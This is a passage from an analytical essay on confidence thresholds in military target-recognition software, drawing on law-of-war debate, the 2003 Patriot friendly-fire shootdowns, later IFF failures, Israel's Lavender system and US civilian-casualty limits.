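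This is a problem for a threshold because a confidence score describes how often the software is right across many similar cases. Suppose 1,000 vehicles receive a score of 0.85 and 850 of them are military, so the score is perfectly calibrated. If 100 of the vehicles are near clinics and only 55 of those are military, the software is right about 55% of the vehicles near clinics and 88% of the others. An attacker who can see the clinic has information that the score leaves out, and doing everything feasible surely includes using it.

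Averages still have legal value, since people also judge a particular truck from their experience with other trucks. In the case of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, the appeals judges asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed, on the available information, that the object was in military use. A well-tested score can support such a belief if the tests covered similar objects and nothing else in view contradicts it.

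An average error rate is weaker evidence than the threshold, because many easy cases can hide a few identifications with a 15% chance of being wrong. The person in the vehicle identified with the least certainty has the same legal protection as everyone else. Meeting a contract's cap on average error alone would therefore not show that each attack met the required standard.

In Sari's view, a system that withholds fire below a set confidence level gives effect to the presumption of civilian status. The level is adequate if a reasonable commander would accept it in the circumstances. The commander doesn't have to choose it, and a program office could set one strict enough for the worst conditions in which forces will use the system. But someone still has to check that the level suits the attack at hand, and the law places the duty to verify on those who plan or decide on attacks. Their criminal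 liability for mistakes is a separate question.

The ICRC takes a stricter view of autonomous weapons, holding that humans must make the legal assessments when they activate the weapon, for every strike it might carry out in its area and period of operation. If the search area contains a clinic, the user could exclude the surrounding streets or apply the clinic's stricter threshold everywhere. Sari replies that nobody can verify a specific target before the weapon has found one, so this position, applied consistently, would make all such weapons unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim.

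According to Sari, some checks can take place after launch. The weapon could send its data back to a person, or break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, though that would severely limit its usefulness. People must take part in verifying a target if they can do so more reliably than the machine and the delay would not be too great a military disadvantage.

He is more cautious about weapons that learn. If a system adjusted its own certainty thresholds, it would be hard to tell whether it was applying a human's legal classification or making a new one. That is a reason to keep those thresholds under human control, whether an engineer or a commander sets them.

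### Policies stricter than the law

Rules of engagement can require more certainty than the law does, but they can't authorize less. For ground combat in Iraq and Afghanistan, the US military defined positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. Schmitt and Schauss treat this definition as policy, not as evidence of a legal threshold. Similarly, a headquarters could require a score of 0.97 as a matter of policy, even if 0.90 would be lawful for the same attack.

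The best-known US example is the 2013 "near certainty" standard for counterterrorism strikes outside the United States and outside areas of active hostilities. Forces had to be nearly certain of the target and nearly certain that no noncombatants would be injured or killed. A recognizer's confidence score covers only the target's identity. If "near certainty" meant 97% for each condition and the two were independent, the chance that both held would be about 94%.

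The standard has changed with each administration. During his first term, President Trump replaced the 2013 rules with looser ones, which the ACLU criticized in *Trump's Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents' Unchecked License to Kill*. President Biden's policy of October 2022 largely returned to the 2013 standards, according to Just Security's *The Biden Drone Playbook*. The policy also required the president's permission for strikes on suspected militants outside conventional war zones, as Kokotakis reported in *Biden Administration Declassifies Two Counterterrorism Memorandums* (2023).

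In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that eased these limits and widened the range of people US forces may target, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. Hegseth responded "Correct" to the report, according to Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025). The directive's text does not seem to be public, so it is unclear whether it still requires any form of "near certainty".

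The Pentagon also largely dismantled its program for preventing civilian harm, against the advice of senior officers. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, reported in August that US forces had killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts and that the backlash might lead to the program's partial restoration.

A threshold fixed in software would not change when policy did. A number chosen in 2023 to represent "near certainty" could, by 2025, be stricter than policy required, which would be lawful but might frustrate commanders. If policy later tightened again, a number chosen under the looser policy could violate the new one until someone changed the setting or told units to stop using it.

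## Whether a tested setting keeps its meaning in a theater

A threshold can go out of date even when policy stays the same, because a theater may differ from the test range in ways that change how often the system is right. The best public evidence is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where US Army Patriot air defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

Patriot recognized targets with programmed rules rather than machine learning. Its software compared each radar track with rules about speed, trajectory and altitude, according to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*. The rules also took account of identification friend or foe (IFF), an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Public accounts don't describe a confidence threshold that crews could adjust, but the rules had a similar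 effect, because broad rules label more tracks as hostile, just as a low threshold does.

### How the software took a Tornado for a missile

On the night of March 22, a British Tornado was on its way back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives this sequence:

1. Before takeoff, the ground crew checked the aircraft's IFF and found that it worked. On the way back, the crew noted that the switches were in the right position.
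2. The pilot began to descend toward the base. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles picked up the aircraft, and the symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them.
3. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply.
4. The track now met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire at one in self-defense.
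5. The crew launched. Their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both men on board.

The Ministry of Defence says the Patriot crew had about one minute. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who took part in the Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootdowns, puts it at less than 10 seconds (Hawley 2007, in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). They may be counting from different moments.

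Patriot crews had something like an abstention rule. A battery commander told FlightGlobal that they may not engage an unknown aircraft in a safe corridor, even if its IFF isn't working. But the rule applies to aircraft, and the software had labeled the Tornado a missile. Recognition software with a separate threshold for each class could have the same gap, because a strict threshold for "hostile aircraft" doesn't protect an aircraft that the software puts in a class with a looser threshold.

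### How an order to get ready launched two missiles

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorizes it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that they had the batteries keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but the battery could not fire until someone switched a launcher to "ready".

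On April 2, two Navy F/A-18s were returning to their carrier when a Patriot battery reported one of them as an Iraqi missile, and the command center labeled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake, and its crew concluded that the missile was heading for them. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident", according to US Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The center ordered the launch of two missiles, and they killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

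Hawley describes the order differently. The officer in charge said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

He also attributes the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. By his account, there was no missile, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 because it happened to be there. A reporter embedded with a Patriot battery had seen operators struggle with such "spurious targets", according to an article reprinted in the AI Incident Database.

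If Hawley is right, the same interference may have caused both batteries' reports. The second report would then have added very little evidence, like the duplicated network report in the earlier air defense example. Interference depends on what else is transmitting nearby, so a test of one battery on a quiet range could easily miss it.

The Air Force had operational control of the Patriot units, and after the second shootdown it barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. This was close to setting a threshold at which Patriot abstains on everything, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get approval. Hawley writes that the decision took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

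### Criteria written for every theater

The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry into the Tornado found several contributory factors, of which the criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles bear most directly on thresholds. Programmers had based the criteria on the many types of missile available worldwide, which made them so broad that a Tornado descending to land fit them. The board thought they should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

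The criteria were broad because they had to work everywhere. Each type of missile added to the list widens the range of flight paths that count as hostile, including some that friendly pilots use. In a theater where the enemy doesn't have that missile, the wider range adds false alarms without adding protection.

The board also faulted the rules of engagement, which were too weak to stop a crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft. Crews had trained on generic threats, not on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery had to reach its headquarters by radio through another battery.

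The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. It found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The battery could send the encrypted query, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used.

A missing reply is evidence of a hostile track only if friendly aircraft usually reply. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of friendly aircraft reply in tests and hostile missiles never do. Silence is then 20 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If the other readings leave the odds even, the software will calculate a 95% probability that a silent track is hostile. In a theater where only 60% of friendly aircraft reply, silence is just 2.5 times as likely from a missile, and the true probability is 71%. The software will still report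 95% because it uses the test figures.

A commander who knows the theater can correct for a changed mix of friends and enemies, but here the sensor performs differently. This track would clear a threshold of 0.90 even though it has a 29% chance of being friendly. Repeating the query doesn't help, because a dead transponder won't reply no matter how often or which battery queries it.

US Central Command ran its own investigation and blamed the misidentification on the failed IFF. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, as American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported. This is compatible with the British findings, because the rules didn't fit the theater and the crew could kill two allies while following them.

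McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, analyzed the Tornado case with a method that looks for unsafe interactions between parts of a system instead of a single failed part. That approach suits the evidence because a working transponder would have saved this aircraft, but another aircraft with a faulty transponder would have met the same criteria.

### Two errors in 41,000 flights

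The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance in the whole war. In the public summary of its classified report, the board called Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths.

During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. Patriot's largely automatic operating protocol would make sense in a heavy missile attack, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft.

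The error rate depends heavily on the denominator. US batteries hit friendly aircraft in two of their 11 engagements, or 18%. Per friendly flight, the rate is two in 41,000, or about 0.005%. An engineer might call the system extremely safe based on the per-flight rate, while a commander might switch it off based on the per-engagement rate.

Both figures are rough. The first is based on only 11 engagements, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. The second counts all flights equally, although some never came near a battery and others probably passed several. Still, the gap between the figures shows how much the mix of friends and enemies matters.

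Testing could hardly have measured the rate of friendly shootdowns per flight directly. To show with 95% confidence that a system shoots down fewer than one friendly flight in 20,500, testers would need about 61,000 flights without an error, about 50% more than the coalition flew in the war.

The Defense Science Board found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, the Army's lessons-learned center noted that too few aircraft had been positively identified in past exercises and tests in the region.

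The board also found that air defense systems shared much less information than people tended to assume, which could leave a battery "very much alone". It recommended better IFF, better links between systems and more control for Patriot operators. The last recommendation depends on operators being able to judge when the software is wrong, but the Army Research Laboratory found that many could not.

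### Crews who could not judge the automation

The laboratory's study began after Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, complained about operators' "absolute trust in automation". He wanted to know how the Army had come to direct 18% of engagements against its own side.

Hawley and his colleagues started their explanation with what they called "undisciplined automation". Designers had automated many functions without working out what was left for the operators, whether people could do it, or how to train them for it. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers didn't fully fix this, and operator training and battle procedures didn't include the warning. The Army assumed that crews would catch the errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

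The Army often gave key positions in Patriot crews to inexperienced people and trained them in routine drills. The culture emphasized "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army's own board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

Patriot's automatic mode is an even clearer case of a setting that lost its meaning. Hawley learned from a contractor's engineer that its engagement logic came from Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and in a nuclear war people might accept a very high risk of error. Patriot works lower down, in much more cluttered airspace. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 because ballistic missiles left too little time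 for manual control, and the apparent success made the Army complacent.

The laboratory's study recommended that soldiers, not the software, make the final firing decision, and that crews gain the much greater expertise they needed to do so. Giving a crew more control without that expertise may achieve little. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

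The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* states that after the war the Army improved the software that identifies and classifies tracks. A later test of new Patriot software still produced simulated friendly-fire incidents that Hawley considered much too frequent. He thought inadequate crew training also undermined the test. If crews help to catch the software's mistakes, the error rate from a test applies only to crews of similar skill, so a program office that tests with its best operators will get a lower error rate than ordinary units can achieve.

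### What each side can take from the Patriot case

People who want commanders to set thresholds can point to the overly broad criteria, which were written years earlier for use anywhere in the world. Those criteria didn't include what staff in the theater could have known: which missiles Iraq had, where friendly aircraft descended and which batteries lacked IFF codes.

But the British board asked for criteria based on the Iraqi threat, not for every commander to choose freely. Engineers could have written and tested an Iraqi version before the invasion. The board's request would fit the proposal for several fixed versions at least as well as the case for letting commanders set the threshold.

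The standby order supports the case for fixed settings. Commanders tried to make the system more cautious in the middle of a war and created a configuration in which an order to get ready could launch a missile. A stricter setting is usually safer than a looser one, but its effects can still surprise people who don't know how it interacts with the rest of the system. Testing the configuration with ordinary crews might have revealed the problem.

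However, the case offers little support for fixed settings in themselves, because the classification criteria were already fixed and tests had revealed errors that the Army did not correct.

A tested range of thresholds, such as 0.93 to 0.99, would have helped only if the tests had included cases like a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder descending toward a battery. The Tornado met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so a score built from those criteria would probably have passed even a strict threshold. The evidence behind the score had become weaker, and the software did not account for this.

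### From programmed rules to learned scores

These lessons apply only partly to software that learns from examples. Crews still need to understand the system, and it is still dangerous to assume that sensors work as well in war as in tests. But investigators could read Patriot's criteria and identify the one that was too broad, whereas a neural network has no such list, so it may be much harder to find out which assumption has failed.

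A learned system could also do better than Patriot did if it gave low scores to objects unlike those in its training data, but learned systems don't reliably do this. Such scores would make a fixed threshold much safer, because the system would abstain more often in an unfamiliar theater and pass those cases to people.

The best-known military example is an experimental Air Force target recognition program that Defense One reported on in December 2021. The program had learned from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then tested it on data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. On the new data, the program was right about 25% of the time, although its confidence was about 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the trial, blamed the training data.

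A user who trusted the 90% figure would expect 10 errors in every 100 identifications and get 75. Under Chow's rule, a 25% chance of being right justifies an identification only if an abstention is at least three-quarters as bad as an error, and few people would think that about a targeting decision. The figures come from a general's remarks, not a published test, and software has improved enormously since then, so they are weak evidence about the error rates of current systems. They still illustrate how a change of sensor and angle can make a system's confidence a poor guide to its accuracy.

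Civilian research found the same problem under more controlled conditions. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) compared several methods of estimating confidence on increasingly distorted images. Every method's calibration got worse as the distortion grew, and good calibration on ordinary images was a poor predictor of calibration on distorted ones. Combining several separately trained models helped.

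More recent work has not removed the problem. Rabanser and Papernot found in 2025 that changed data adds a separate loss of performance, and they think reducing it takes more robust training. The certification procedure Liu and colleagues published in 2026 handles changed conditions partly by withholding certification.

Whether a new threshold can fix the problem depends on the scores of the wrong identifications. In an invented example, a recognizer in a new theater identifies 200 objects with scores above 0.90 and gets 50 of them wrong.

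| Where the errors fall | Scores above 0.90 | Wrong | Scores above 0.97 | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly at lower scores | 200 | 50 (25%) | 100 | 4 (4%) |
| Evenly across all scores | 200 | 50 (25%) | 100 | 25 (25%) |

In the first case, raising the threshold to 0.97 cuts the error rate from 25% to 4%, so a commander with an adjustable control could fix most of the problem. In the second, the same change discards half of the identifications without changing the error rate, and neither a commander nor a program office can fix that by choosing a different threshold.

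The two cases look identical on the operator's screen, and coverage may not fall in either. To tell them apart, a unit would need some objects whose identity it knows. Suppose it checks 20 of these that score above 0.97 and keeps using the system only if at most one is misidentified. A system like the first would pass about 81% of the time, and one like the second about 2% of the time.

A check this small could not certify a 1% error rate, which takes at least 299 correct identifications, but it could catch a failure as severe as the one in the Air Force trial. Units could use their own vehicles and captured equipment, although these may not resemble the enemy's hidden or damaged vehicles. The senior officer who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended a similar check for IFF, between each aircraft and a control authority after takeoff. Directive 3000.09 already requires monitoring for changes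 that call for new tests, and a check like this would provide measurements for that monitoring.

### The Red Sea and Kuwait

IFF failed again in the Red Sea in December 2024. During an attack by Houthi forces from Yemen, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s. One hit a jet, whose two crew members ejected safely, and the other narrowly missed a second. The ship's crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

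The Navy's investigation found problems much like those of 2003. The ship's IFF had failed intermittently, and its data link for sharing aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. People on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the system labeled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators partly blamed a "false belief" that the IFF and data link were working.

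The sailors on watch may therefore have given too much weight to the lack of a friendly reply, as the software did in the IFF example above. The Navy later found that the IFF problem affected ships well beyond the Gettysburg and began fixing the software, The War Zone reported. Investigators also found that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him.

The official summary, quoted by Janes, cites a lack of integrated training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and of cohesion in the carrier's group. None of this shows that someone had set an identification threshold too low. The Navy redacted many of the conclusions, so a setting could have played a part, but the published findings concern broken equipment and a crew that didn't know it was broken. A stricter threshold would have helped only if the software had taken the faults into account.

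Even less is known about the loss of three US F-15Es in Kuwait on the night of March 1, 2026, US Eastern time. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses and said all six crew members survived. Press reports later blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. Both types of aircraft carry IFF, and The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) called the pilot's failure to identify the jets the most important open question. No inquiry seems to have answered it publicly, so the incident is not yet evidence about identification settings.

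The same is true of an F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026. Two days later, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reported that the US military attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The military is still investigating.

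## Whether thresholds are loosened under pressure

Test results for a threshold no longer apply once someone changes it, even in a theater that matches the test range. Opponents of adjustable settings expect commanders to change them mostly to get more identifications, especially when targets run short or a war goes badly. No military seems to have published a log of its confidence settings, so the evidence comes from numerical limits that became public through journalists, spokespeople and internal documents.

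The most useful cases are the war in Gaza, the US-led air war against Islamic State (ISIS) and face matching by British police. They involve two kinds of limit. Lowering the confidence threshold lets forces act on weaker evidence of who a target is, while raising the casualty allowance lets them kill more bystanders along with a target whose identity they assume. Public debate often confuses the two, but a safeguard on one doesn't prevent the other from being loosened.

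### Lavender's scores

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) is the main account of the Israeli system of that name and draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers for the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. The officers said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a fighter in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned from data on known members and searched for the same traits in the rest of the population.

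Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning", which trains software on examples of suspected militants and a much larger group of people whose status nobody has confirmed. Because the training data include no confirmed civilians, a score of 80 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance that someone is a militant. Like the likeness scores in Kerns's tool, it mainly shows how closely a person resembles the examples.

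Someone then has to decide which score is high enough. In a 2023 lecture about such a system, an Israeli officer introduced as "Col. Yoav" said that his unit ranked the results and set the threshold, and that people made the final decisions.

A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days when too few people had a high enough score, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Superiors were shouting, "Bring us more targets." The number of people marked peaked at 37,000, but it kept changing with the threshold officers set.

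B. seems to describe two changes. Officers accepted lower scores, and at times they also used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, after which the system began to mark police officers and civil defense workers. A limit on the error rate would guard only against the lower scores. If the definition includes police officers, marking one counts as a correct identification, so the measured error rate may not rise. A certified threshold would therefore offer little protection unless the certificate also fixed the definition of the target.

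### The 10% error rate and the 20-second check

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, according to Abraham's sources. The army then let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

If the sample contained 300 people, the 95% confidence interval for the 90% accuracy figure would run from about 86% to 93%, but only for the threshold and definition in use when staff drew the sample. Suppose the system marked 20,000 people at that threshold, and officers then lowered it until the system marked 37,000. If the system was right about only 70% of the 17,000 it added, the number of people wrongly marked would rise from 2,000 to 7,100, and the error rate from 10% to about 19%. The 90% and the 37,000 come from the officers, while the sample size,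 the 20,000 and the 70% are hypothetical. Nobody has published error rates for different thresholds.

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant and checked only that the target was a man, for example by listening to his voice. This human check could not catch most of the errors, which B. said arose because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

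Another officer defended the practice. He said verification was worth an analyst's time when the target was a senior commander but not when it was a junior militant, and that in war people have to accept the machine's margin of error.

### The Israeli military's description of the system

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute the basis of this account. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It called the system "simply a database" that cross-references intelligence sources to keep information on members of armed groups up to date. It said the database is not a list of people whom forces may attack, and that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions and any further restrictions in IDF directives.

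If this description is complete, Lavender has no confidence threshold that anyone could have lowered. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) offers a way to reconcile the two accounts, suggesting that the software may fill the database automatically, using preset parameters that describe what analysts are looking for. A parameter that determines who enters a database can work much like a threshold. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* also infers that the IDF probably has some threshold for deciding whether a strike is warranted.

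A later investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), supports parts of both accounts. It drew on New York Times interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Sixteen people described databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, one of them code-named Lavender, which resembles the IDF's description. But three officers said that in some units, an entry in Lavender was enough to confirm that someone was a militant. Other officers would confirm it only if they overheard the person talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. The IDF denied that relying on Lavender alone was policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who did so.

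Much of this could be true at once, because the directives may have required an independent check that some units stopped making when they had too many names to review. In those units, a display threshold would have become an engagement threshold without anyone changing the number.

B.'s account is the main evidence that officers lowered the threshold itself. Kingsley doesn't report it, and Human Rights Watch relies on press reports when it says officers set the threshold. The 2023 lecture shows that officers chose a threshold for a similar system, but not that anyone later lowered one. B. used Lavender and had no obvious reason to invent the detail, so his account deserves some weight, but it doesn't establish how often the threshold changed, by how much, or who approved the changes.

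A second officer described similar pressure elsewhere in the process. When the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to a tracking system that alerted the military when any of them came home. He told Abraham that he did this entirely on his own initiative and that such decisions "were not made at high levels".

### The Israeli allowance for civilian deaths

The evidence for a looser casualty allowance is much stronger. Kingsley and his colleagues reviewed military records and verified the orders with officers who knew about the orders. The military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, and maintained that its methods were lawful.

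| Date | Limit on civilians whom a strike could endanger |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Often zero, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more |
| October 7, 2023, 1 p.m. | Up to 20 per strike, even for the lowest-ranking fighters, on a mid-ranking officer's authority |
| October 8, 10:50 p.m. | A total of 500 per day across all strikes |
| October 10 | No daily total |
| November 5 | More than 10 only with special permission, if the target is a low-ranking militant who poses no imminent threat to troops |
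| Late January 2024 | Special permission for nearly all strikes that endanger more than 10, except those on the most senior commanders |

Israeli protocols already had four levels of risk, with limits of zero, 5, 10 and 20 civilians. Within hours of the October 7 attack, the military leadership, rather than unit commanders, made the highest level the standard. One objection to the compromise discussed earlier, which also relies on a short menu of settings, was that the loosest setting would become the usual one, as happened here.

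Military officials described the daily total as a precaution. It would have allowed 25 strikes a day at the full limit of 20 civilians each. Michael Schmitt, the law professor cited earlier on doubt in targeting, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might have read the daily total as a quota to fill.

Abraham's sources give somewhat different numbers for how many civilian deaths were allowed in a strike on a junior militant. One said up to 20 and another said up to 15. B. said the limit was 15 in the first week, then fell to five and later rose again. B. said the limit of five made attacks very difficult because a militant's whole family was often at home with him. Different units may have applied different limits, or some officers may have misremembered.

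The IDF says that it assesses the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each target individually. It could do this even with an upper limit of 20, since officers could still reject a strike that would kill 12 people for little gain. Abraham's sources said that the IDF did not weigh strikes on suspected junior militants case by case.

A senior officer explained the order to the Times by saying that the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat and feared an invasion from Lebanon. The Cipher Brief published a rebuttal of the Times investigation, arguing that Israel's earlier precautions went beyond what most law-abiding countries do, and that a ground campaign of up to five divisions was nothing like previous wars in Gaza.

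This argument reasonably supports some change, because supporters of adjustable limits want them to respond to the stakes. It is less convincing as a defense of the change that mattered most, extending the highest limit to the lowest-ranking fighters. A greater threat to the country doesn't by itself make each junior militant a more valuable target. A defender could answer that an army is mostly junior soldiers, so Israel could not have defeated Hamas by attacking only its leaders.

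### How the two limits combine

A high casualty allowance and a low confidence threshold compound each other's harm. In a hypothetical example, forces attack 1,000 homes, killing the target and 10 bystanders in each, and the software misidentifies 10% of the targets. The attacks on the 100 homes without a militant kill 1,100 people: 1,000 bystanders and 100 people whom the software mistook for militants.

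| Error rate | Bystanders killed per home | Total deaths | Deaths in homes without a militant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 11,000 | 1,100 |
| 20% | 10 | 11,000 | 2,200 |
| 10% | 20 | 21,000 | 2,100 |
| 20% | 20 | 21,000 | 4,200 |

If the number of attacks stays the same, a looser threshold doubles the number of people who die for no military gain, while total deaths don't change. In practice, it also produces more targets and therefore probably more attacks. A casualty forecast would not reveal the problem, because it counts everyone the software marks as a militant as one.

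The effect of a civilian casualty limit also depends on how the military estimates the number of civilians present. On November 16, 2023, Israel struck a house on the edge of Gaza City while, by the military's account, trying to destroy a tunnel. The military usually estimated how many people were in a building from phone use in the wider neighborhood. By that method, only a handful of civilians would have been left in the house, so a limit of 20, 10 or even 5 might have permitted the strike. Two surviving brothers told the Times that 52 people were inside and at least 42 died.

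The available data can't show how many deaths resulted from the higher allowance. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as in any comparable period it had recorded. But the military also attacked far more targets, gave fewer warnings and used many one-ton bombs. Eleven officers told the Times that the military rarely tried to count the civilians killed when it reviewed strikes. Sources told +972 Magazine that, to save time, the military had stopped doing its usual damage assessment after strikes on suspected junior militants, so it often did not know whether the target had died.

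Officers disagree about why the limits later became stricter. Kingsley mentions a global outcry and a need to conserve ammunition. An officer quoted by +972 Magazine said the mass bombing of junior militants ended after a week or two, mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah. A shortage of bombs may therefore have restrained the attacks as much as concern for civilians did.

### The US casualty cut-off value

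Against ISIS, the United States used a similar number, called the noncombatant casualty cut-off value. If a strike was predicted to kill more civilians than this, the officer in charge had to seek approval from a higher authority, in some cases the president. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes tiers of approval, with each range of predicted deaths assigned to a level of command. The value did not determine whether a strike was lawful.

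The limit on civilian casualties was originally meant in part to free commanders to act. Defense Daily traces it to October 7, 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. A drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer forbade the shot because four people around him might have been civilians. Peter Gersten, who ran the drone operation and later became a senior commander in the campaign against ISIS, said that US Central Command then held a conference to agree on limits in advance. A commander whose strike stayed under the limit could go ahead despite a lawyer's objections.

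The limit has been tightened as well as loosened since. It was 30 at the start of the Iraq war in 2003 and as high as 26 for some targets during the troop surge that began in 2007. In Afghanistan in 2010, it was nine. In the war against ISIS, which began in 2014, it was zero for most targets until the end of 2016, according to Gersten. These were different wars and kinds of target, so the numbers don't form a trend.

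In the fall of 2015, Central Command handed riskier strike decisions to the commander of the campaign, Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland. The allowance for civilian casualties also rose, six unnamed defense officials told Military Times (2016). Strikes that risked them had been very limited exceptions, but several areas now had an allowance of up to 10. An area could be as small as a city block, and the permission might last only a few hours.

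The pressure came from a more aggressive strategy and from targets that could disappear while a commander waited for approval. In April 2016, Vanden Brook reported in *Pentagon acknowledges riskier airstrikes, more civilian casualties* that the military had publicly confirmed the delegation for the first time, about six months after it happened. A spokesman said the delegation had not led to more civilian casualties, and the Pentagon said its targeting standards had not changed.

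Even where officers still needed approval from above, it may not have restrained them. Gersten recalled that when he asked General Lloyd Austin, head of Central Command, for permission to risk about 15 civilian deaths, Austin agreed "100 times out of 100" and left the judgment to him. That is probably a figure of speech, and Gersten presumably asked only about strikes he thought justified. Having to wake a four-star general may also have discouraged weaker requests. But if Austin always said yes, the effective limit was Gersten's own judgment.

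In December 2016, new rules allowed lower-level commanders to authorize strikes that had previously needed a senior leader's approval, The Washington Times (2017) reported.

### What inquiries could attribute to the US changes

Civilian deaths seemed to rise in early 2017, and The Cipher Brief reported that some people asked whether looser rules were the cause. The best-known strike from that period is weak evidence that they were. On March 17, 2017, a US aircraft bombed a building in Mosul to kill two snipers, and more than 100 civilians died. Military investigators found that the bomb had set off explosives that ISIS had planted. The general who approved the strike did not know that so many people were inside and, according to the investigating officer, would have refused if he had known.

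A casualty limit would not have stopped the strike, because it applies only to the deaths planners predict, and their prediction was wrong, as it was for the house in Gaza City. A higher headquarters might have asked for more surveillance, which bad weather had prevented for two days, but the known findings don't establish that it would have.

The effect of the new rules on the whole campaign is also unknown, partly because counts of civilian deaths differ so widely. By April 2016, the Pentagon had acknowledged 21 civilian deaths, while Airwars put the number at more than 1,000 (The World, 2016). The World also cited an investigation that found significant weaknesses in how the Pentagon examined such claims. For the whole war, Airwars' *2019 Interim Better Practice Recommendations for DoD* (2019) gives more than 2,750 alleged incidents and local claims of up to 28,000 deaths. The new rules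 could have doubled the real number of deaths without clearly changing the official count.

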